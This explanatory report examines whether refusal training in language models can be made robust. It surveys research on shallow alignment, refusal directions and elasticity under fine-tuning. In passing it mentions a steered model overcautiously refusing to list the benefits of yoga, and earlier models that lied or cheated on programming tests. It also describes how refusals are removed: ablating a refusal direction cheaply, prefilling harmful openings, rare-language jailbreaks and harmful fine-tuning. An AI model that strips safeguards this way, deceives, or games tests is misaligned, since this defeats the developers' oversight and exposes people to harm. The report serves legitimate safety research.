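# Can refusal-based AI safety be made robust when alignment is poorly understood?

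## Refusal training and the case against relying on it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do software agents that write code or browse the web. The models learn from a great deal of text, some of it dangerous, and the companies that build them do not want them to explain, for example, how to make a bomb. One of the companies' main remedies is refusal training, in which they teach a model that already has its general abilities to decline harmful requests. This is part of alignment, the wider effort to make a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend.

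Refusal training works reasonably well in ordinary use. Its critics object that nobody knows precisely what the training changes inside a model, and that someone who can modify the model can easily remove the refusals.

### From pretraining to refusal

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text, and when it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its processing units. These strengths, called weights, number in the billions or trillions and determine what the model does. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The pretrained model has broad knowledge but does not reliably refuse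 any kind of request.

Post-training is shorter and shapes how the model behaves. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then let it write its own and reward the ones that people rate highly. Training on examples is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning is general-purpose, which causes much of the trouble. A developer can use it to instil refusals, a law firm to improve a model's drafting, and someone with bad intentions to remove the refusals.

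*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the typical reply of a refusal-trained model to a request such as how to make a bomb, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." The paper, by researchers at OpenAI, describes how the company trained its o1 and o3 models to reply this way. Engineers attached the company's written policy to a sensitive request, had a model reason about the policy and answer, and used a second model to filter out unsafe answers. They then trained on the request without the policy, paired with the remaining reasoning and answer, so that the model would learn to apply the policy unprompted. In a further round of training, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

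Yuan and colleagues nonetheless call this approach brittle. They asked o3 in two different wordings for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the question opened by asking how to light the material, even though the information requested was the same. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge the apparent intent of a request, which users can easily disguise. For GPT-5, the company therefore instead rewarded answers according to how safe and helpful they were. That should help against misleading wording, but it was not meant to stop someone who can change the model's weights.

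### What an outsider can reach

A safeguard's value depends on how much access a user has to the model. Bengio and colleagues list seven degrees of access, from models that no outsider can use to full publication of weights, data and code. Three levels are enough to analyze tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activity to weaken its safeguards.

At the lowest level, people can only send prompts to a model that runs on the provider's computers. They can still try to trick it with cunning wording (a "jailbreak"), and the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they have ten attempts. But the provider keeps a good deal of control, because it can screen requests and answers with separate filters, close an abuser's account, or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in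 Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and restored the previous version, after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

Some providers also sell fine-tuning. The customer supplies training data, and the provider trains and hosts a modified version of the model. The customer influences the weights but never holds them. The provider can inspect the data before training and filter the model's answers afterwards. Even so, Casper and colleagues point out that several published demonstrations of tampering used these services.

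The third level is full possession of the weights. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. A thief who copied the weights of a hosted model would be in the same position, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Whoever holds the weights can switch off any outside filter that came with them, so the developer's only remaining protection is whatever it built into the weights. The developer also can't take a release back. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and no later correction will reliably reach those copies. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by less than a year.

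### The argument and its history

Critics have assembled the case against relying on refusal in pieces since 2022. In order, it runs as follows.

1. Developers cannot say what alignment training changes in a model, or why its effects carry over to situations that the training did not cover.
2. Refusal training suppresses dangerous abilities without deleting them.
3. Suppression is cheap to undo.
4. So refusal cannot carry the weight of safety once someone can modify the model.

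The earliest argument against relying on refusal training was that refusals are easy to remove. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) reviewed existing protections and noted that fine-tuning or clever prompting could bypass alignment. A year later, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) raised the same concern about hosted models. Existing safeguards could restrain a model in use, but they did not cover customers with fine-tuning rights, and even harmless, commonly used training data weakened refusals to some extent. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) described the safety training of the time as fragile and easy to remove, and called for methods that would survive modification. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging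 Face, a site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models whose refusals people had removed by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

The best-known image for the idea that refusal merely covers an ability is the "wrapper". It comes from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, in which Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) studied models fine-tuned on tasks generated by fixed rules. They found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying abilities. It typically added a minimal transformation, the wrapper, that made an ability only seem to have changed. When they trained the models further on a task where the hidden ability was useful, it returned within a few steps. These tasks are very different from a chatbot declining to discuss explosives, so the result may not apply to refusal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research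 into the internal workings of models, still describes safety training as a suppressive and potentially fragile wrapper. Shallow alignment, in which safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, fits the same description.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted 18 open problems into three groups, one of which was the scientific understanding of language models. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, and cannot offer the quantified assurances that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide. Safety training also generalises unevenly. Models have sometimes complied with a harmful request because the user wrote it in a language rare in the training data or put it in the past tense.

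The conclusion depends mostly on premise (3), because if refusal training is easy to remove, the conclusion follows whatever makes it easy. Premise (2), that the abilities survive, supplies a reason, since reviving something a model can already do should take less training than teaching it afresh. Premise (1), the lack of understanding, is less closely tied to the others. Refusal training might be fully understood and still be easy to remove, or might last even though nobody understood it. But developers who don't know what holds a refusal in place can't tell which modifications will dislodge it, so it is very hard for them to promise anything. Premise (3) is a claim about present methods and could become false.

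### Who disagrees

Hardly anyone claims to have a full explanation of alignment training, but some researchers find its results encouraging anyway. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. This is some evidence that the training generalises in practice. The same essay lists adversarial robustness among the problems not fully solved. A good score on the developer's version of a model is also weak evidence of how the model will behave after someone else retrains it.

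Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous abilities in place, but some other safeguards may not. With data filtering, developers remove dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it, which leaves less for someone tampering with the model to uncover.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, from March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the field wrongly treats safety as something a model has or lacks. They compare the hope for a misuse-proof model to the hope for a computer that nobody can use for bad things. On this view, the brittleness of refusals is largely to be expected, and protection belongs elsewhere. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply published two months later, partly agrees. It argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that a blanket rule either way does not help anyone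 choose. The reply seems right, but the choice narrows when users hold the weights, because they then control the surrounding system too.

Developers who publish their weights disagree on more practical grounds. They argue that a particular model is safe enough to publish even without refusal as a barrier to tampering. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) reports that this version still performed below o3, a hosted model that the company rated under its "High" threshold for biological risk. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar exercise for the company's Inkling models, including a fine-tuning study to bring out their worst-case abilities. The lab concluded that release was unlikely to add material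 risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. Both companies in effect accept the conclusion that refusal cannot be relied on (4). Their argument gets harder to make as models improve. Bengio and colleagues also point out a weakness in comparing a model with those already in circulation, since a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal.

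Some people also object to the purpose of refusal training and do not want it at all. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told NPR that models are tools, akin to search engines, and that a very small set of companies should not decide what is acceptable. He has no reason to dispute that refusal training is easy to remove.

### Two meanings of "robust"

Part of the dispute is over what "robust" means. It can mean a guarantee that no modification will bring the harmful behaviour back, or just that bringing it back takes an attacker a lot of effort. Researchers measure that effort as tamper resistance, which is how much data, computation and skill it takes to undo a safeguard while keeping the model useful.

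Casper and colleagues rule out any guarantee that safeguards will hold against someone who has a model's weights. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". They do not prove this general observation, but it is hard to dispute in the limiting case, because someone with unlimited data and computing power could train a dangerous model from scratch, and starting from another developer's weights should not make that impossible. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) likewise finds that no current solution offers "hard guarantees", but holds that combining several measures can reduce the risk meaningfully.

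Henderson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that adapting a model to a harmful task should take so many resources that an adversary would rather start from scratch. A defender can work towards this by making the model need more examples or more computation to learn the task. Let *T* be the resources needed to tamper with a protected model, and *A* the resources needed for the attacker's easiest alternative route to the same ability. A rational attacker chooses the easier route, which requires min(*T*, *A*). Raising *T* above *A* therefore adds no further protection, and the developer doesn't control *A*. Starting from scratch may take a lot of resources, but Henderson and colleagues also observe that malicious actors can instead use an equally capable model if one is openly available. A developer therefore gains rather little from hardening its weights if a rival publishes comparable ones unprotected.

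Measuring the effort each attacker needs to remove a safeguard also has a problem, because the first person to succeed can upload the altered model, and everyone else then only has to download it. The thousands of altered models on Hugging Face show that people do share them. The relevant measure is therefore the effort required of the most capable person who is willing to share. Requiring enough effort may deter that person too, or delay the altered model while defenders prepare. But a defence that stops most individuals may protect against most of them only until somebody else succeeds.

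### Misuse and misaligned aims

Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use, where a person uses a model to cause harm, from malfunctions, which include a loss of human control over the system. The case against refusal mostly concerns malicious use. Its premise is that somebody wants dangerous help and the model's training is the obstacle.

Much of the public debate over whether alignment is "solved" is about the model's own aims. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable, although earlier models that lied or cheated on programming tests had given cause for concern. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, is more cautious but also considers most current models pretty well aligned. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*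 quotes Leike's warning against confusing solvable with solved.

Success there would not answer the critics of refusal. A model could have excellent aims at release and lose them when a stranger fine-tunes it; *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* made this point in 2023 about models whose initial alignment is "impeccable". Conversely, refusals that no outsider could remove would not prevent a model from pursuing bad aims of its own. The two problems share the first premise, because a developer who cannot say what alignment training changed cannot easily tell whether a model declines a request because of its aims or out of a superficial habit.

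## What refusal training changes inside a model

The obvious place to look for such a habit is in what a model writes. Models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step they give every token in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers can therefore feed the same text to a pretrained "base" model and its refusal-trained version and compare the probabilities. They can also examine the internal activity that produces those probabilities. Refusal is now one of the better-mapped behaviours of language models, so it is a fair test of the critics' premise that nobody can say what alignment training changes.

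### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and chat versions of two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer from another model. At each position in the answer, they measured how much the base and chat versions differed in their predictions of the next token, given the instruction and the answer so far.

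Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At position *k* it is

D(*k*) = Σ *p*(*v*) × ln( *p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*) ),

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, *p* is the aligned model's probability for that token and *q* is the base model's. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. It grows as the aligned model comes to favour tokens that the base model considers unlikely.

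Suppose only two tokens are possible. At the first position, the aligned model gives "Sorry" a probability of 95% and "Sure" 5%, while the base model gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.80), or about 1.34. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model's probabilities are 55% and 45% and the base model's are 50% and 50%, so the divergence is about 0.005. In this invented example, training has changed the probabilities for the first token more than 250 times as much as those for the twentieth, as measured by divergence.

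The real models showed the same pattern, with far higher divergence over the first few tokens than later. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. Training can therefore bring the product to zero by bringing only the first factor to zero. In the extreme case where the second factor stays at 1, the model would never start the harmful answer but would always finish it if something else supplied the first token. Actual models are less extreme, but when Qi and colleagues had the aligned models continue answers that already began harmfully, the rate of harmful completions rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

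Llama-2's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions, while its base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers began the base model's answers with "I cannot", that rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" to 2.1%. The base model had evidently learned from ordinary text that people who start by apologising and declining seldom go on to comply. Safety training can therefore get most of its measurable effect by making that opening likely.

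Refusal training has little effect beyond the start of an answer, which Qi and colleagues attribute mainly to the training examples. People who write example answers do not begin a harmful one and then break off to refuse. When developers instead reward a model's own answers, the model soon opens nearly all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, so it hardly ever produces a half-finished harmful answer for training to penalize.

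In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look for the cause in the gradients that training uses to adjust a model's weights. Gradients measure how much a small change in each weight would improve the model's predictions. They argue that early tokens produce stronger gradients for two reasons. A late token depends on more preceding text, which dilutes its signal. An early token also influences every later prediction, so the weights behind it receive contributions from many terms of the training objective, while a late token contributes only to its own term. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of an answer, falling to about 0.5.

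That decay fits both explanations. Bach and colleagues also counted the tokens that were more probable under the base model than under the aligned model, and treated them as signs of unfinished training. The count is hard to interpret, because safety training has already lowered the probability of these tokens. Most of them were punctuation and formatting, and the researchers compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

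The two accounts predict different results from better training examples. If weak gradients were the whole problem, examples of late refusals should help little. But when Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 further on answers that start harmfully and turn into refusals, the divergence at later positions rose a good deal and harmful completions became rare. Missing examples therefore seem to be a large part of the cause. This is the more hopeful explanation because developers choose the examples.

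*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) offers a more general theory. Li and Kim observe that a model able to fulfil a malicious request must already have the knowledge to do so. They hypothesize that safety training leaves that knowledge unchanged and teaches the model to classify requests as safe or unsafe and answer the unsafe ones with a few stock refusals. An older and broader hypothesis holds that all alignment mainly teaches a model which format to answer in.

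If the task is that simple, a small part of the network should be enough to do it. Li and Kim classed 1.3% of the computing units in Llama-2-7B-Chat as serving only safety. When those units were removed, the model's average rate of harmful answers rose from 10% to 66%, while its average accuracy on ordinary tests fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. This strongly supports the critics' claim that refusal is added alongside a model's abilities and does not replace them.

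Li and Kim also compared a model's internal activity on a harmful request alone with its activity when a refusing or complying phrase followed the request. In aligned models, activity on the request alone was closer to activity with the refusing phrase, while in unaligned models it was closer to activity with the complying phrase. They describe this evidence as necessary but not sufficient, because training may also make subtler changes that their hypothesis misses. The difference between the models appeared throughout the network, from early layers to late ones, so "shallow" is a fair description of where refusal acts in the answer but not of where it occurs in the network.

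### A direction for refusal

A model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, its activity at a given token is a long list of numbers, 1,536 of them in one small Qwen model and 5,120 in a larger one. This list can be treated as a point in space, and a direction in that space as a fixed set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the activity's score along that direction. With only two numbers, the activity (3, 4) scores 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), whereas (4, −3) scores 0. Models seem to represent many concepts as directions, with text about a concept scoring high along that concept's direction.

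Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly always have a similarity close to 0, so a value of 0.5 is a considerable resemblance.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the direction in the internal activity of 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, that best separated harmful from harmless requests. Because this separation could be a by-product, they also tested whether the direction affected the models' behavior. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers suppressed activity along it. Increasing that activity made them refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga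 on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Scores on most tests of general ability barely changed.

The result was striking because refusal might have been inseparable from everything else a model does. In this case, understanding refusal better also made it easier to remove, which bears on the critics' claim that suppression is cheap to undo (3). Arditi and colleagues put the cost of producing a non-refusing version of a 70-billion-weight model at under $5 of computing.

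Arditi and colleagues claim less than their paper's title suggests. They present the result as an existence proof and say that the meaning of the direction remains unclear. It might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that has a simple name. Something other than this direction evidently also produced refusals, because the altered version of the largest Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests without the developer's default safety instructions, but to only 4.4% with them.

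Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for further directions that influence refusal. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions. A cone is the set of all directions made by adding a few basic directions in any positive amounts. Every direction in these cones influenced refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grew.

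Several directions might still reflect a single mechanism, even if they are perpendicular, because later layers mix them together. Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, under which two directions count as independent only if suppressing either leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed or came very close. Suppressing several of them together had more effect than suppressing one, which suggests that they reflect different mechanisms.

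A search for directions that control refusal could find ones the model never uses in practice. To check, the researchers looked for text that would shift activity along one of the independent directions, and found some. They could not rule out other regions that also influence refusal, so a defence built around the known directions might leave others exposed.

### Recognising harm and declining to help

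Arditi and colleagues left open whether the direction they found represented "this is harmful" or "decline this". *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined activity at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the standard formatting that follows it. The paper found that models represent the two concepts separately, and partly at different places in the text.

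The useful cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the user's request, the model's internal representation of an accepted harmful request resembled those of other harmful requests, but by the end of the formatting that follows, it resembled those of other accepted requests. Wrongly refused harmless requests first resembled other harmless requests, then other refused ones. In Llama 2, the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

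Zhao and colleagues then showed by experiment that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects. They told a model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and allowed only the answers "Certainly" and "No". The model answered "No". Pushing its activity along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but pushing it along the refusal direction did not. When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and pushing its activity along the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

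The bomb case is more telling. If the refusal direction represented a judgment of harm, strengthening it should have made "Certainly" more likely. It produced "No" instead, presumably because "No" is a typical refusal word. Zhao and colleagues accepted much of this interpretation when a reader questioned their terminology. They replied that the direction mostly triggers refusal words, and that whether models represent the broader idea of declining to answer remains an interesting question.

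The representation of harm also seems harder to disrupt than the refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that further training to accept harmful instructions had minimal impact on it. Some jailbreaks likewise reduced the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely in place. *HARC*, a July 2026 study of the same two signals, reports that they are separable both while the model reads the prompt and while it writes its answer, but only at certain layers. At other layers they merge. *HARC* also reports that the harm signal can reappear during the answer after a jailbreak has suppressed it in the prompt.

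These findings change what "suppression" means in the critics' argument. A model that has lost its refusals may still represent a request as harmful without acting on it. If so, the provider of a hosted model could use a monitor to read that harm signal directly.

### Different grounds for refusing

Models refuse for many reasons besides danger, such as lacking an ability or a fact, or being asked a question too vague to answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and failure to comply, including hate speech, requests for unsupported abilities, incomplete questions and harmless prompts that models wrongly turn down. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Some of this similarity may come from the method, since most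 of the directions were computed using the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison.

Yet pushing a model along any of the 11 directions had much the same result: it refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. One led it to stress that it was not human, another to say it was confused, and another to cite the law. At the strongest settings the models refused nearly everything, which would hide most differences in refusal rates between directions, but weaker settings gave broadly the same trade-off.

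Joad and colleagues explain this by breaking the activity into finer features. A small core of features was active across all kinds of refusal, and a long tail of others was associated with particular subjects or styles. Suppressing the direction for safety refusals removed most of those refusals but left about 30% to 50% of the refusals based on missing information or ability. They also cite earlier work showing that base models already refuse to some extent. On this view, refusal training strengthens mechanisms formed in pretraining, which fits what Qi and colleagues saw when they gave base models an apologetic opening.

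*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt in a set might ask for the phone number of a fictional person, which the model cannot know, and another for the number of a real person whose privacy it should protect. The other two are near-identical prompts that the model can properly answer. The matching matters because ordinary tests of ignorance and of safety differ in subject and wording, and a researcher could easily mistake those differences for a difference in mechanism.

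Son and colleagues found that the shift in activity from answering to refusing was similar for safety refusals and refusals from ignorance in all six models they examined, with a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. A simple classifier trained to spot safety refusals also spotted refusals from ignorance 80% to 86% of the time, but one trained on refusals from ignorance managed only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Signals specific to each kind became clear only in the final layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model first selects refusal and then the reason for it.

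*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports contrary evidence from questions that have no possible answer. Across 11 models, the signal for recognising such a question was almost at right angles to the safety-refusal direction, with a similarity of 0.087. The direction for responding to the flaw was just as unrelated to safety refusal (0.08), so the difference between recognising a problem and acting on it, which also exists for harm, may be only part of the explanation. The choice of prompts may explain more. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models refused when they should, whereas a model can deal with a faulty mathematics problem by pointing out the fault, which is hardly a refusal. The "commit, then specify" account probably holds for plain refusals but should not be extended to every case in which a model recognises that it cannot answer.

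### Whether the training method matters

Most of these maps describe finished models, whose developers trained them in different and often undisclosed ways. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) instead took three base models and taught each to refuse by three methods. In imitation training, the model copied example answers. In reasoning training, the examples also explained why a request was safe or harmful before giving the decision. In preference training, the model learned to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt.

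In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer. The second is the percentage of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused. Lower is better for both.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 17.2 |
| Imitation | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
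| Reasoning | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
| Preference | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

Preference training led to the fewest harmful answers in every model, but the models still refused about a third of the harmless prompts. Reasoning did best on harmless prompts in Gemma and Qwen, but led to many more harmful answers than preference training.

Training with reasoning also seemed to spread refusal across more of the network. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much each layer's activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama and Qwen, the difference peaked between layers 22 and 30 after imitation or preference training, then declined. After training with reasoning, the difference rose gradually, without a sharp peak.

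A second measurement complicates this finding. The researchers swapped parts of the network's activity between matched harmful and harmless prompts to see which components caused refusals. In the Llama model trained with reasoning, a single component in layer 31 had the dominant effect, whereas preference training left the effect diffuse. In Gemma, imitation and preference training spread the effect evenly across components, and reasoning training made it uneven. Reasoning training therefore spreads the refusal signal across layers but does not reliably spread the cause of refusals across components, and the spread across components matters more for avoiding a single point of failure.

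Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusal that is not concentrated in a few components, that developers can strengthen without harming general ability, and that small, targeted changes can correct. No method achieved all three. Easy correction is also in tension with tamper resistance, because anyone with the weights can make the same small changes a developer can.

The study used only one model size per family, and its preference training used a different amount of data from the other methods. When the researchers ran the same Gemma model twice, it refused 7% of the harmless prompts the first time but complied with them the second. The experiments tested hostile prompts and temporary changes to the models' internal activity, so they do not show whether refusal that is spread more widely through a model would survive further training.

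### What the maps leave out

The premise that developers cannot say what alignment training changes (1) is too strong if applied to refusal. Refusal training makes certain response openings much more likely, and it probably amplifies a tendency the base model already had. In the models they have examined, researchers can find activity that controls refusal and distinguish it from activity that tracks harm.

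The premise that alignment is poorly understood is better supported when it comes to why a model classifies a request as harmful. A harmfulness direction shows that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and roughly where it does so, but not which features of a request led to the classification or how the model would classify requests unlike those in the researchers' samples. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies across categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more uniform. They leave open whether safety training gives models a deeper grasp of harm or mainly teaches them when to refuse.

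Researchers can study how refusal carries over to new cases by testing it in rarer languages, where it is weaker. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless counterpart, into 18 languages and tested them on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One model complied with about 8% of the harmful prompts in the languages best represented in training data, and with over 70% in the less common ones. These figures count any answer that was not a refusal, so some of the answers may not have been very useful.

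In the moderately rare languages, a simple classifier could still detect harmfulness from the models' activity quite accurately, even where the models complied. The harm signal was present but did not push the activity far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In some of the rarest languages, the harm signal itself was weaker. These two faults need different repairs, so distinguishing them is more informative than reporting only a failure rate.

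But it explains the results only after the fact. The amount of training data in a language predicted the broad trend, yet one language fared much worse than others with similar amounts. One way of rewriting the prompts made responses far less safe in some languages and, in one model, safer in others than in English. Ifebi and colleagues had to test each combination to discover these differences.

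*Risk and Refusal* (2026) studies how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. It notes that earlier work had left unclear whether the general refusal mechanism causes refusals in these conversations, and whether suppressing it would lead to a suitable reply.

Model size is another gap in the evidence. Researchers have found a single refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion weights, but the finer studies of different kinds of refusal and of training methods used models with fewer than 10 billion. Joad and colleagues explicitly make no claim about much larger models, whose internal mechanisms may be richer or more redundant. This work requires access to a model's internal activity, so only the companies that run the most capable models could do it on those systems.

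## Why later training wears refusals away

A model's training often continues after its release. A clinic might fine-tune one model on medical questions, and a software firm another on its own code. Researchers reported in 2023 that such training can weaken refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful, and researchers still disagree about why. Shallow alignment is part of an explanation, because when safety training mostly changes an answer's first few words, later training has little to undo. But it doesn't explain why unrelated training should undo that change at all.

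### Alignment as the smaller dataset

Pretraining uses vastly more text than alignment does, and Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training therefore disturbs alignment far more than it disturbs pretrained behaviour. They call the tendency to revert towards pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

The argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A good predictor makes a good compressor because it can assign short codes to likely tokens. Under an ideal code, a token with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Training a model to predict a dataset better is therefore the same as shortening the code for that dataset. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, and the code that is shortest overall will mostly suit the largest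 dataset.

Suppose a model has learned from a pretraining set of size *N*₁ and a much smaller alignment set of size *N*₂, and someone adds a third set that is smaller still. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the resulting changes in how well the model compresses the first two. The main theorem of Ji and colleagues is that

Δ₂ / Δ₁ ≈ *c* × *N*₁ / *N*₂,

where *c* does not depend on the sizes. They liken the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force runs through both, and the weaker spring stretches further.

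TinyLlama, a small open model in their experiments, learned from up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining text. If its developers had aligned it with 10,000 examples of 300 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in all, the pretraining dataset would be a million times larger than the alignment dataset. With *c* equal to 1, further training that worsened the model's fit to the pretraining text by a ten-millionth of a bit per token, far too little to notice, would worsen its fit to the alignment data by a tenth of a bit per token.

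The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the datasets are statistically independent, although alignment examples share languages and many subjects with pretraining text. It also assumes that the probabilities of possible responses follow the same heavy-tailed distribution in every dataset, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. More seriously, the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and usually includes none of the earlier data, so pretraining can influence the model only through its lasting effect on the weights.

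The sign is also a problem. The paper's formula subtracts the code length from a constant, so a rising value should mean better compression, but the paper treats the rise as deterioration. The ratio between the two changes is the same either way, but the theorem alone does not establish that alignment gets worse.

The experiments are better evidence. In one, researchers saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones, and later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. On safety data the difference was sometimes tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for one pair.

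In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off, as expected if the models were approaching their pretrained behaviour. The same pattern appeared when models were trained on positive film reviews and then negative ones, and when the order was reversed, which suggests that the effect is not specific to safety. The decline was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama snapshots that had seen more pretraining text. If that trend continued, alignment would become more fragile as models grew.

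### What the slide back leaves behind

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that small base models kept traces of alignment after it was reversed, whereas elasticity alone would have left them much as they were before alignment. The researchers aligned the models, reversed the alignment, and picked snapshots that behaved about as safely as the original. These snapshots still gave the alignment data a higher probability than the original did. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 in the original model, −1.152 after a short first round of alignment and −1.041 after one eight times as long. Models with a longer first round also relearned their alignment faster when the researchers repeated it.

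Huang and colleagues split the effect of fine-tuning into a "driving force" from the new data and a "rebound force" from the model's own current habits. In the simplest version of their theory, which ignores similarities between different tokens and examples, the rebound is proportional to

*R* = −*a* × Σ *p*(*i*)² + (1 − *a*) × Σ *q*(*i*)².

Here *a* is the probability of a safe answer, *p*(*i*) is the probability of token *i* coming next in a safe answer, and *q*(*i*) is its probability in an unsafe one. A negative *R* pulls the model away from safety. The sums of squares are large when answers nearly always begin the same way.

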